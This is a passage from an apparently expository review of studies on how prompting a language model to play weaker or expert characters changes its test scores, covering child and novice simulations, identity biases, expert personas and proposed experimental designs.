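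Milička still thinks the network matters. In his terms, the trouble with counting letters is a limit of the substrate that affects the entities built on it. He also thinks that reasoning about a network's design is a better way than testing to prove what it can never do. Merrill and Sabharwal, whom Millière and Rathkopf cite, proved mathematically that networks of the standard design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, however good the prompt, though they can do more if they write out intermediate steps. Such a proof gives much stronger grounds for saying that a network cannot do something than a failed search for prompts does.

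The most defensible approach is to attribute a score to the weights and the character together, as in S(w, c, T), and to make claims about the weights alone only when some character succeeds or it has been proved that none can.

Many current systems include more than a network and a prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that calls the model, gives it tools and stores its notes. An agent that explores a maze may keep a map in a file and consult it at each turn. The map is part of the system but not the network, so a test of the network alone would leave it out. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this with a well-known philosophical argument that a notebook someone reliably consults can be part of that person's mind.

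Something outside the network can also block an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that stops every harmful output before a user sees it. The network and the filter together cannot produce hate speech, but the network still has the general ability, which the filter masks. The network lacks what they call a deployment-specific ability, the ability to do something in the setting where people use it. They also note that a person may be able to do something with a model that the model cannot do alone. For example, an inexperienced programmer might write malware with help from a model that could not write it unaided. Claims about what people can do with models need a separate analysis.

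Harding and Sharadin propose drawing the boundary of a model from what they call the fixed-point perspective. On this view, it makes sense to treat whatever stays the same across all evaluations of a model as part of that model, and whatever varies as a background condition. If a school app always places the description of Tom before the pupil's question, and every evaluation goes through the app, then the description is part of the model being tested, and that model cannot give the boiling point on Everest. When an engineer with direct access to the network removes the description, it becomes a background condition again, and the model can give the boiling point.

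Under this rule, an ability can depend on who has access to what, even though nothing inside the network changed when the engineer joined the evaluators. Harding and Sharadin accept this because they regard the boundary of a model as largely a convention, which people should choose according to what they want to find out. The rule is still useful in practice because readers of any test need to know what the tester had access to. Someone who tests a chatbot through its website, behind hidden instructions that never change, may be testing a different model from a colleague who reaches the same weights through a programming interface and writes every instruction. The two could report opposite results about "the same model" and both be right.

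## Experiments that prompt a model to play a weaker character

Since 2021, several groups have measured how far a prompt can lower a model's score without any change to its weights. An early experiment used prompts that named no character. Chen and colleagues took 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises graded by running the submitted code against tests. For 30 of them, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count off by one or a one-character typo. Code like this often runs without an error message but gives the wrong result.

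Each prompt contained either no solved exercises or three, drawn at random from those 30 and placed before the one Codex had to solve. When there were three, their solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Some prompts also included a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy solutions than when it contained correct ones. Adding a comment that asked for correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no solved exercises in the prompt than with three correct ones, so its performance on the plain prompt was below what the same weights could achieve.

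The gap between buggy and correct prompts grew with model size, and Chen and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger models. But part of that growth could occur because larger models solve more exercises and so have more to lose. With one attempt per exercise, a Codex model with 300 million weights solved 13.2% of HumanEval and one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. If bugs in the prompt made every model fail a quarter of the exercises it would otherwise solve, the small model would lose 3.3 points and the large one 7.2, even though both lost the same proportion. The gap would have to grow faster than the score to show that larger models follow faulty code more closely.

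Chen and colleagues doubted that unfamiliar input explained much of the gap, and they had chosen types of bugs they expected to be common on GitHub. The comparison supports their view, because the correct and buggy prompts had the same layout and differed by only a few characters. It seems unlikely that such a small change made one prompt much less familiar to the model than the other.

### Characters of different ages

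Codex had only the code to indicate what sort of programmer it was continuing, but other experiments state the character's age. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 simulate 1,296 children aged one to six in conversation with a parent. The simulated children took two standard tests of whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one, a puppet called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look, and the right answer is the cupboard, because he doesn't know about the move. In the other, a candy box turns out to contain pencils, and the child has to say what a twin sister will expect to find in it. Real three-year-olds often fail such tests, and most children pass by four and a half.

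The simplest prompt stated the child's age. The second asked the model to explain, as an expert in child development, how this understanding grows, and then to continue the conversation. The third gave no age but began with about a hundred turns of recorded talk between a parent and a child.

Accuracy generally rose with the simulated age, and both models gave mostly correct answers when playing six-year-olds. On the chocolate test, GPT-3.5-turbo improved gradually with age, while GPT-4 was usually right even when playing a one-year-old. GPT-4 matched real children best when it had explained the psychology first. GPT-3.5-turbo matched them best when the prompt stated the age or supplied the recordings, and its accuracy didn't follow the children's pattern when it had to explain the psychology first.

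GPT-4's success when playing a one-year-old is weaker evidence than it looks. Milička and colleagues calculated accuracy only from answers that named one of the two relevant places or objects, and counted replies such as "I don't know!" separately. GPT-4 rarely gave irrelevant replies except when playing one-year-olds, so the accuracy figure for that age leaves out the largest share of answers. The stories are also famous, and Milička and colleagues think it plausible that the training data contained them.

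One transcript shows how a weak character can be right by accident. A simulated two-year-old correctly says that Maxi will look in the cupboard, and the model added a note in brackets explaining that a child this young doesn't yet understand that other people have different beliefs. But a child who didn't understand this would have said the drawer, so the note explains a mistake the character didn't make.

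*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) uses a game in which knowledge matters less. The player chooses between two slot machines ten times and tries to find out which one pays more. The researchers prompted Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with phrases such as "If you were a 4-year-old" and ran thousands of games for each age. Earnings rose with the character's age up to 20, with characters aged two and four earning less than those aged 13 and 20, and did not change significantly from 20 to 60.

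They also modelled how the characters chose:

P(first machine) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U),

where V is how much more the first machine seems to pay, U is how much more uncertain its payout is, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. A large β₁ means that the player sticks with what has paid well, and a large β₂ means that the player tries the machine it knows less about. Between ages 2 and 20, β₁ rose and β₂ fell, as in real people. This is some evidence against the idea that "4-year-old" merely made Vicuna's choices noisier. Noise would pull both numbers towards zero, so if β₂ was positive to begin with, the youngest characters would have had the lowest β₂, and they had the highest.

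The character's age had its largest effect in a third task. ChatGPT described 196 car models in up to 45 words each without naming them, and an image-recognition network matched photographs to the descriptions. The network was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it wrote as a 20-year-old. Guessing would give 0.5%. As a two-year-old, ChatGPT described different cars in similar words, as a real toddler surely would. The 4% therefore reflects how toddlers talk, and only the 54.9% is evidence of what ChatGPT knows about cars.

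### Wrong subjects and social identities

A character can also be weak because it is an expert in something else. Salewski and colleagues gave Vicuna multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exams in 57 subjects. Vicuna did best as an expert in the exam's own subject, less well as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and worse still as an expert in a distant one. They scored the answer letter to which Vicuna gave the highest probability, and Vicuna wrote no working, so the experts' advantage did not come from longer reasoning. Where Vicuna scored near chance, as in high-school macroeconomics, the choice of character affected its score less consistently. When ChatGPT described birds as a bird expert, its descriptions led to correct identification of photographs about twice as often as when it described them as a car mechanic, and the same held in reverse for cars.

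Car mechanics probably know less about birds than ornithologists, but no similar difference in knowledge explains why ChatGPT described both birds and cars better when prompted to play a white person than when prompted to play a black person. Vicuna, by contrast, described cars better as a black person.

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) is a much more detailed study of identities. The researchers assigned 19 identities, covering race, religion, gender, disability and politics, to four models and tested them on 24 datasets that ranged from mathematics and law to programming. They averaged the results over three wordings of the instruction, one of which called for answers that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". That wording encourages the model to guess what such a person would know, but Gupta and colleagues think none of the identities justifies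 a lower score.

The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 scored over 35% lower when prompted to play a physically disabled person or a religious person than when prompted to play "a human". These losses are relative, so a score of 60% would fall below 39%. On college chemistry, the religious character scored 69% lower. Scores did not drop significantly for characters described only as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person. When asked directly, the same model answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability.

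Many of the errors were refusals, such as the disabled character saying that it could not do calculations because of its disability. Refusals made up 58% of that character's errors and 49% of the religious character's, but less than 11% for characters defined by race, gender or politics. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard refusals as non-attempts, and Gupta and colleagues did much the same when they compared pairs of characters only on questions that both had answered. Large gaps remained in those comparisons. For example, a Trump supporter scored 39% below an Obama supporter on college mathematics, though this comparison used a single wording and a single run.

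Telling the model not to refuse, or not to rely on stereotypes, had little or no effect. Adding a relevant profession to the character worked much better. "A physically disabled historian" lost far less accuracy on history questions than "a physically disabled person". This is good evidence that the model's weights supported many of the answers that the character without a profession had missed.

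The share of identities that did significantly worse on at least one dataset did not fall steadily as models changed. It was 80% in the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 and in Llama 2, 100% in the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, and 42% in GPT-4-Turbo. All these models are now years out of date, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

### Newer models playing novices

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report that models prompted to play novices show too much knowledge. Many are by education researchers who want simulated pupils for trainee teachers to practise with. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, concludes that simulated pupils are good enough for trying out ideas but can't replace observing real students, partly because models are poor at reproducing misconceptions.

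Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared GPT-4.1 with ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. At each of 630 steps, they prompted GPT-4.1 to generate what a novice would say next. It often produced most of an expert solution. After one student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 reconstructed the whole problem and worked through it to the hydrogen yield. Adding the problem statement and the tutor's feedback to the prompt made its replies longer and even more coherent compared with the students'.

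GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. It put their average chance of getting the next step right at 69%, or 83% with the fuller prompt, when they succeeded about 36% of the time. Borchers and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts minimal and did not describe how novices think, so their results show only what a bare request for a novice produces. A more careful prompt might have produced a weaker novice. The lowest score an evaluator finds depends on which prompts they try, as does the highest.

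More detailed instructions don't solve the problem. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a profile that listed what it knew and which misconceptions it had to keep. Human annotators had marked where pupils departed from their profiles. The pupil showed knowledge or methods it should not have had in 66.9% of these departures in a subtraction lesson, 55.4% in a science lesson and 36.5% in an addition lesson. The sample included only conversations with at least one departure, so these percentages don't measure how often pupils departed from their profiles.

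Xu and colleagues then replayed the moments where a simulated pupil had shown knowledge its profile ruled out. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original subtraction and science pupils, broke the subtraction profile in 61.7% of trials when it received only the teacher's last question and in 88.3% when it also received the earlier conversation. In the science lesson, adding the conversation raised the rate from 21.6% to 37.3%. A test made of isolated questions would therefore have overstated how well the model played an ignorant pupil in a lesson. These rates are approximate because language models did most of the judging, and a human check agreed with their majority verdict 81% of the time.

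More capable models generally kept to the profile better, which fits janus's argument that a better predictor should play a weak pupil better. GPT-4 fits the argument less well because the one-year-olds it played were unusually knowledgeable. Milička and colleagues suspect that post-training caused this. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. When Xu and colleagues set GPT-5.5 to reason at length, it broke the profile slightly less often on single questions but more often in conversations. *StudentSim* (2026) found almost no progress on chess data, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.23 for fidelity and the much older GPT-4o scored 0.22. Both scored below baseline models that track a learner's state.

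*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" a method of solution, so expert knowledge keeps shaping its reasoning even when it plays a beginner. This theoretical argument goes further than the experiments, in which simulated children do sometimes fail in childlike ways. Still, some researchers have stopped relying on prompts because they worry that simulated novices will drift into expertise. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead changes the model's weights to alter what it knows, so the resulting novice's failures may reflect real gaps in knowledge.

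### Imitation, stereotype and distraction

A model may score low in these experiments because it is accurately imitating a weak speaker. It may also be following a stereotype, playing a kind of person as weaker than such people really are. Or the text added to set up the character may distract the model from the question. Imitation and stereotype could work identically inside the network, because text about people contains both accurate portrayals and stereotypes. Telling them apart requires comparing the model's performance with that of real people.

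Newer models still exaggerate some traits. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 characters with 26 attributes each and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. Real groups usually differ on such traits by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. Characters assigned high and low levels of a trait should differ by more than that, but in Qwen3-32B they differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. But on moral questions, a character's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. These results show that models exaggerate some differences between characters and not others, but they don't show how much this lowers test scores, because Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether answers were correct.

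Adding background to a prompt can also lower a model's score, even when the background is relevant. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to approach a new research problem as a particular scientist would, and rated from 1 to 5 how closely the result matched what the scientist had written. Llama 3.1 scored 3.22 with no background, 3.13 with the scientist's own earlier work in the prompt, and 2.94 with somebody else's work. The larger drop, with somebody else's work, is harder to interpret, because the model might have been distracted by that work or might have imitated it.

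An experiment can separate the three explanations by adding real novices, who answer the same questions, to the control prompt that is equally long and odd but describes a competent speaker. That speaker should be ordinary, since a brilliant one could raise the score and hide the distraction. In the invented example from earlier, the default assistant scored 72% and the novice character 41%. Suppose that the two new groups scored as follows:

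| Who answers | Score | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 72% | |
| Competent character, equally long and odd prompt | 68% | 4 points: distraction |
| Real novices | 55% | 13 points: accurate imitation |
| Novice character | 41% | 14 points: stereotype |

This division assumes that the effects are additive. It also needs a check on individual questions, since a character and a group of people can both score 55% while getting different questions wrong. An accurate imitation should choose the same wrong answers as real novices and repeat a misconception on every question with the same structure, while errors from distraction should be less regular.

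The older experiments already have part of this design. The age prompts differ only by a number, the Codex prompts differ by a few characters, and Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between "a human" and no character. So telling the model to play someone did not by itself lower its score, and distraction is a poor explanation of their results. The lower scores they did find look like the effect of stereotypes, because they chose identities that give no reason for a lower score. Imitation is a more likely explanation for the simulated children, but Milička and colleagues compared them with published findings about child development rather than with children who had the same conversations.

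### From a character's failure to the weights

A weak character's failure is compatible with complete ignorance whether the character is accurate or a caricature, so the distinction makes little difference to what we can infer about the weights from the failure. In the Codex experiment, the evidence of ability was the better code the model wrote after correct examples.

Distraction is different, because a network that loses track of a question when the prompt is long or strange has a real weakness. That weakness will also affect users whose own prompts are long or strange, and it may remain when the same network plays a competent character.

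A weak character's correct answers can be more informative than its errors. If a model is prompted to play a pupil who subtracts incorrectly, but it repeatedly subtracts correctly, its weights must support correct subtraction. One correct answer is not enough to show this, particularly on a test like Maxi's, where there are only two likely places to name and a faulty attempt to give the wrong one can produce the right one.

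These experiments don't show what happens inside the network before a wrong answer, such as whether Codex had computed the correct code before it produced a faulty version.

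## Experiments that prompt a model to play an expert

Prompting a model to play a small child can lower its score, so prompting it to play a professor might raise it. If it did, the default assistant's score would understate what the model can do without retraining. Many users start their prompts with "You are an expert in" in the hope of better answers.

Testing the idea requires comparing the expert with the default assistant, which early studies often didn't do. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used characters to improve performance. Fifteen of them tested only OpenAI's models, and some had no condition without a character. Salewski and colleagues' experiment with subject experts is one of the papers without that condition, so it doesn't show whether any expert did better than the model did when asked the question alone.

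### Early claims

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) claimed that expert characters could "drastically" improve a model's answers. For each request, GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph describing a suitable expert, then answered as that expert. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with plain ones and preferred the expert's answer 48.5% of the time and the plain one 23%.

This preference doesn't show that the expert answers were more accurate. When asked about the structure of an atom, the model gave sound answers with both prompts, but the expert answer was longer and also covered isotopes. Across all requests, expert answers averaged 138 words and plain ones 108, so GPT-4 may have preferred the expert answers for their thoroughness. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the technique on reasoning benchmarks, where answers are right or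 wrong, and found an average gain of only 1%. The paper calls the gain significant, but it reports a p-value of 0.21, so chance could easily explain the result.

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, by Kong and colleagues, also reports gains. For problems about flipping coins, the model played a coin, a character with no professional expertise.

Van Buren (2023), in *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae*, called the advantage of expert prompts "substantial" and added two demonstrations. In one, GPT-4 wrote a conversation between the physicist Richard Feynman and a colleague named Noether about a recent experiment on light passing through a slit at two separate moments. The characters eventually derived the interference pattern, whereas a plain request for information about the experiment had produced almost nothing. But Van Buren wrote some of Noether's lines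 himself. In them, she noticed an error in the mathematics, proposed looking at the frequencies, and suggested leaving the slit open for longer than an instant. The plain prompt included none of these hints, so we can't tell whether the hints or the characters improved the result.

### Tests on questions with right answers

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried 162 characters on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, balanced over 26 subjects. Of the characters, 112 had occupations, and the others were people such as a mother or a friend. They tested nine open models from four families, with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. In the prompts, they told the model either who it was ("You are a lawyer") or whom it was talking to, and they used the question alone as the baseline.

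None of the 162 characters significantly improved on the question asked without one. Most made no significant difference, and a few made the answers worse, as the ecologist did with Mistral. For two of the Qwen2.5 models, no character made a significant difference. Experts in the question's field did better than other characters by 0.4 percentage points. Telling the model that it was talking to a lawyer worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer, which would be surprising if the benefit came from playing the part.

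The study could still have missed a small benefit. A score of 70% on 2,410 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a test of one model playing one character could easily miss a gain of 1 point. Zheng and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by pooling results across models, and they would have detected a large general benefit.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) assigned 162 characters to seven models and compared them with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Every model's behaviour varied more between characters than between paraphrases. Some of the questions were about beliefs and values, though, so the extra variation isn't all in accuracy.

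Basil, Shapiro and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 report, *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*.

### What an expert prompt should do

*Principled Personas* also asks what effect a character *ought* to have on performance. Let M(p, T) be the score on task T with character p, and M(∅, T) the score with no character. The advantage of a character is then

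Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T).

Luz de Araujo and colleagues set three requirements:

- An expert in the task's field should have an advantage of at least zero. They don't require a positive one, because a good model should be competent without being told to act like an expert.
- Details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name, should have no effect. The measure is the lowest advantage in a group of such characters, and it should be zero.
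- Relevant details should have the effect one would expect, so that, for example, a graduate outperforms someone with only a primary education. The measure is Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of characters, subtracts the share in the wrong order from the share in the right order, and so runs from −1 to 1. If a broad expert scores 70%, a focused one 73% and a niche one 72%, two of the three pairs are in the right order and τ is 1/3.

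One study tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, covering mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some of the expert descriptions came from a fixed list, such as "an expert in biology". Gemma-2-27B wrote others to fit each question, at three levels of specialisation, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation. Other prompts gave the model one of twelve names, one of six favourite colours, one of six levels of education, or expertise in the wrong field.

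Models met the first requirement, doing no significantly worse when they played an expert, on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. When it played a focused expert, it improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, playing a niche expert, did significantly worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Averaged over models and tasks, the focused and niche experts brought significant gains, while the broad experts and those from the fixed list did not.

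Part of those gains may come from information in the description. Gemma-2-27B wrote each description after reading the question, so it could name the relevant topic, such as elastic collisions. In one set of tasks, the model must answer from a passage that researchers have falsified, and the right answer is the one that matches the passage. For these tasks, Gemma-2-27B received an example description of an expert in using information from passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". The quoted words are an instruction for solving the task and would probably help a model playing any character.

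Relevant details had a small effect. Each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points on average, each step in specialisation 0.8, and each step closer to the task's field 0.2. Moving an expert from an unrelated field to the task's own field takes two steps, so it added about 0.4 points, the same as Zheng and colleagues found on different questions.

Irrelevant details, such as names or favourite colours, significantly changed the worst-case score on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

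These worst-case figures exaggerate the effect of a typical name. If twelve names had the same true success rate and independent errors, the lowest score would on average fall about 1.6 standard errors below that rate, or more than 3 points on a test of 500 questions. Picking the best of many prompts biases scores upward in the same way. The effect is still real, because the averages over all names and colours, which don't depend on picking the lowest score, also showed a significant loss.

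The researchers tried three remedies. The first added instructions that the character's expertise should shape the answer and that irrelevant details should not. The second had the model answer without a character and then revise its answer as the character. The third combined the two. All three tended to make the smaller models perform worse. In the two models with at least 70 billion weights, they reduced the effect of irrelevant details and kept expert characters from lowering performance. The two remedies that used revision also tended to weaken the effect of relevant details, probably because the model stuck to its first answer. Revision is therefore a poor way to measure a character's performance, since much of the score reflects the default assistant's answer.

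### Choosing the best character for each question

Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked, for each question, whichever character had done best on it. They treat this figure as an upper bound, because picking the best character requires knowing the right answers. The figure also counts lucky guesses as successes.

Suppose ten characters each answer four-option questions by guessing at random. All ten get a question wrong about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so at least one is right on about 94% of questions. An evaluator who credits the best character on each question would therefore report a score of about 94% for a model that only guesses. With 162 such characters, the score would be practically 100%.

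Real characters draw on the same knowledge in the model's weights, but picking the best character for each question can still inflate the score on questions that the model has to guess. Suppose that the invented model with a default score of 72% took a 500-question test with four options per question. It could reach 72% by knowing 313 answers and guessing the other 187, getting about 47 of those right. If ten characters guessed independently on those 187, at least one would be right on about 176 of them. Per-question selection would then give 489 out of 500, or 98%, with no more knowledge than before. If the characters all made the same guesses, selection would add nothing, so the gain depends largely on how much their errors differ.

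Characters could also have lasting strengths in different subjects, as a chemist and a historian would. If so, it should be possible to choose the right character from the question alone. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training small language models to choose a character, using 70% of the questions for training and 20% for testing. One model identified each question's subject area, with 78% accuracy, and then picked the character from that area with the best record in training. Another tried to predict directly which characters would succeed.

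Most of these methods did only slightly better than choosing a character at random, and for Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. All of them fell far short of the upper bound. This suggests that much of the gain from per-question selection is luck, though a better predictor might have found patterns that these methods missed. An evaluator could check more directly by rewording each question and seeing whether the same character still does best. They could also run ten paraphrases of the default prompt and pick the best one for each question, to see how much of the gain has nothing to do with characters.

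*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) uses software that chooses one of 38 experts from the wording of the question. It does this before the model answers, so the answer's grade cannot influence the choice.

### Knowledge and presentation

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that characters may help with some kinds of task and harm others, so the effects cancel out in an average. They tested 12 characters: eight experts in fields such as mathematics and writing, and four defined by their behavior, such as a critic and a safety monitor. In their main comparison, the score on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a character to 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one.

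A judge model marked answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Long expert descriptions raised the mark by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. These changes are uncertain because the marks for individual categories often have standard errors of around 0.4 or 0.5. The safety monitor had a clearer effect, raising the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. This is useful to a developer concerned with safety, but it leaves fewer attempts from which to measure what the model can do.

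Hu and colleagues suggest that recalling facts depends on pre-training, while format, tone and refusals depend on post-training, and that a character prompt strengthens the second at the expense of the first. Their results for individual models support this only in part. The matched expert lowered the MMLU score of all five models they report in detail, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Default | Matched expert | Average of 12 characters |
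|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

When Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to play an expert, its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A preference for one answer letter, or answers in a format that the marking couldn't handle, would explain this better than a loss of knowledge. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU questions and found no significant effect from any of 162 characters, so that model's losses here may depend on how Hu and colleagues worded and placed their prompts.

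The claimed gains in presentation do not appear in every model either. Prompting Mistral-7B to play the matched expert lowered its scores in all eight categories of open-ended question, including writing and role-play. The two R1 models, which had learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, scored higher in reasoning, coding and science with almost any character. Experts did no better than randomly chosen characters, which suggests that the extra text in the prompt caused the gains.

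Hu and colleagues then built a system, PRISM, that uses characters only where they help. The model writes its own practice questions, answers each with and without an expert description, and judges which answer is better. The expert answer has to win whichever order the two are shown in. A small add-on to the network is trained to reproduce the winning answers without the description, and a switch is trained to choose when to use it. For Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM left the MMLU score at 71.7% and raised the average mark on open-ended questions from 7.56 to 7.76. Because PRISM trains new weights, this result is evidence about the model's latent competence, not about what a prompt alone can achieve.

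The switch activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of harmful requests. So one can predict, to some extent, whether an expert prompt will help with a type of task, even though Zheng and colleagues could hardly predict which character would answer a particular question correctly.

### Open-ended work

On a multiple-choice question, an expert can do little that a layperson with the same knowledge wouldn't. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had asked a chatbot to act as, say, a cardiologist or a data scientist. They made a second version of each request without the role and added the same checkable instructions to both, such as a fixed closing phrase or an exact number of sentences. Eight models answered both versions in conversations of up to five turns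 with a simulated user.

Most models gave more expert answers when prompted with a role. On a 1-to-5 scale for depth of expert content, Qwen3.5-397B rose from 3.24 to 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash from 3.28 to 3.80 and GPT-5.4 from 3.45 to 3.83. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not change significantly. One example was a request for a way to detect sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the answer was a generic prediction method. When "as a data scientist" was added, the answer included a technique for rare cases and a warning that the fluids usually given for sepsis can make a brain injury worse.

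These marks came from a judge model, so Ji and colleagues checked them in several ways. The gains in depth remained when they compared answers of similar length and when judge models from other companies marked a sample. Three human annotators also largely agreed with the main judge on depth. But the effect on factual correctness was positive with some judges and negative with others. The experiment therefore shows that a role can make an answer deeper and better organised, but not whether it makes the answer more accurate.

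The decline in instruction-following was large and easier to measure, since a program checked the added instructions. The share of answers that followed all of them fell in every model, by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 for Llama-3.3-70B. Answer length did not explain the drop. The drop also fits poorly with Hu and colleagues' suggestion that character prompts strengthen instruction-following, although their evidence came from a judge's marks rather than strict checks.

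Unsupported detail was a much smaller problem. Models with a role tended to add slightly more statistics, institutions and citations that nothing in the conversation supported. Ji and colleagues did not check whether these details were false. The difference disappeared once they allowed for answer length, because longer answers gave the models more opportunities to add such details.

Whether the expert "performs better" here depends on what counts as success. A hospital that wants clinical judgement and a program that needs exactly eight sentences could rank the same two answers differently. The model can also infer from the role what the user wants, because a person who asks for a cardiologist's view probably wants technical detail. The default assistant may have been able to provide that detail but had no indication that the user wanted it. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the role may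 have changed what the model attempted more than how well it could succeed.

### Lowering and raising a score

These results suggest that prompts can lower performance a lot but raise it only a little. The evidence that they raise it only a little is fairly good for questions with right answers. General gains from expert characters were around a point or less, and larger gains on particular tasks came with losses on others. However, the models in the two large tests date from 2024 or earlier, and none had more than 72 billion weights.

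A prompt can lower a model's score drastically, but merely mentioning a weakness often doesn't. Gupta and colleagues found losses of over a third from assigning a model a social identity alone, but newer models that play novices often show more knowledge than a novice would have. In *Principled Personas*, scores rose by an average of 0.7 points per level of the character's education, or only 3.5 points from an uneducated person to a graduate.

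Some asymmetry between gains and losses follows from arithmetic. A model that scores 90% on a four-option test can lose 65 points before it reaches the level of guessing, but it can gain only 10. A fair comparison divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction, or uses tasks on which the default score is about halfway between guessing and perfect. Some asymmetry would also follow from Janus's claim that the network sets an upper limit on its characters' skill but no lower limit.

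Open-ended work is an exception to the second half of this asymmetry. A few extra words in the prompt raised the depth of Qwen3.5-397B's answers by almost a full point on a scale of 1 to 5, so its default assistant was well short of what the model could produce. The asymmetry seems to hold best when the question already makes clear what a good answer is.

### Is the default assistant already near the best character?

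Post-training could explain why expert prompts improve performance so little. If post-training rewards correct answers, it should favour a knowledgeable character, and asking that character to be an expert would change nothing important. Prompting the model to play a different character could then lower its performance much more than raise it.

Gupta and colleagues' results fit this account. Adding a profession to a disabled character restored much of the accuracy the model had lost when playing that character, so mentioning expertise can raise a weak character's score. The default assistant may have had no such loss to recover. But the profession might also have worked only by cancelling the stereotype about disability, in which case the result shows little about how close the default is to the model's best performance.

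The differences between models in Ji and colleagues' study fit this explanation less well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth from a role, as one would expect if its default were already an expert. But its default depth score was 3.26, almost the same as Qwen3.5-397B's 3.24, and Qwen reached 4.20 with a role. Claude's default answers may have been nearly as deep as these roles could make them, but other models gave deeper ones.

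The result also depends on which default the expert is compared with. Hu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with its standard system prompt, the hidden instruction that normally comes before a user's words, and with an empty one. It scored 68.4% on MMLU with the standard prompt and 64.0% with the empty one. An expert character that scored 66% would therefore be an improvement only over the empty prompt.

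All the models in the two large accuracy tests had already gone through post-training to follow instructions. Those tests therefore can't distinguish a default that post-training has moved close to the best character from a network in which characters never had much effect on accuracy. Testing a base model alongside the assistant made from it could. The two explanations predict different patterns, shown here with invented scores:

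| Condition | Post-training moved the default | Characters never mattered much |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, neutral speaker | 50% | 50% |
| Base model, best expert | 68% | 51% |
| Default assistant | 70% | 70% |
| Assistant as best expert | 71% | 71% |

The last two rows, the ones current studies measure, are identical. In the first column, the base model already reaches 68% when the prompt names an expert, so post-training mainly changed which character answers by default. In the second column, post-training must have raised the score in some other way, perhaps by adding ability or by teaching the model to treat the text as a question to answer.

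A base model may not answer a bare question, so its neutral prompt could be a short transcript in which an unnamed speaker answers questions. The experimenter could then change only the description of the speaker. The questions and the number of solved examples would have to stay the same in all four conditions, and the experimenter should use a separate set of questions to choose the best expert.

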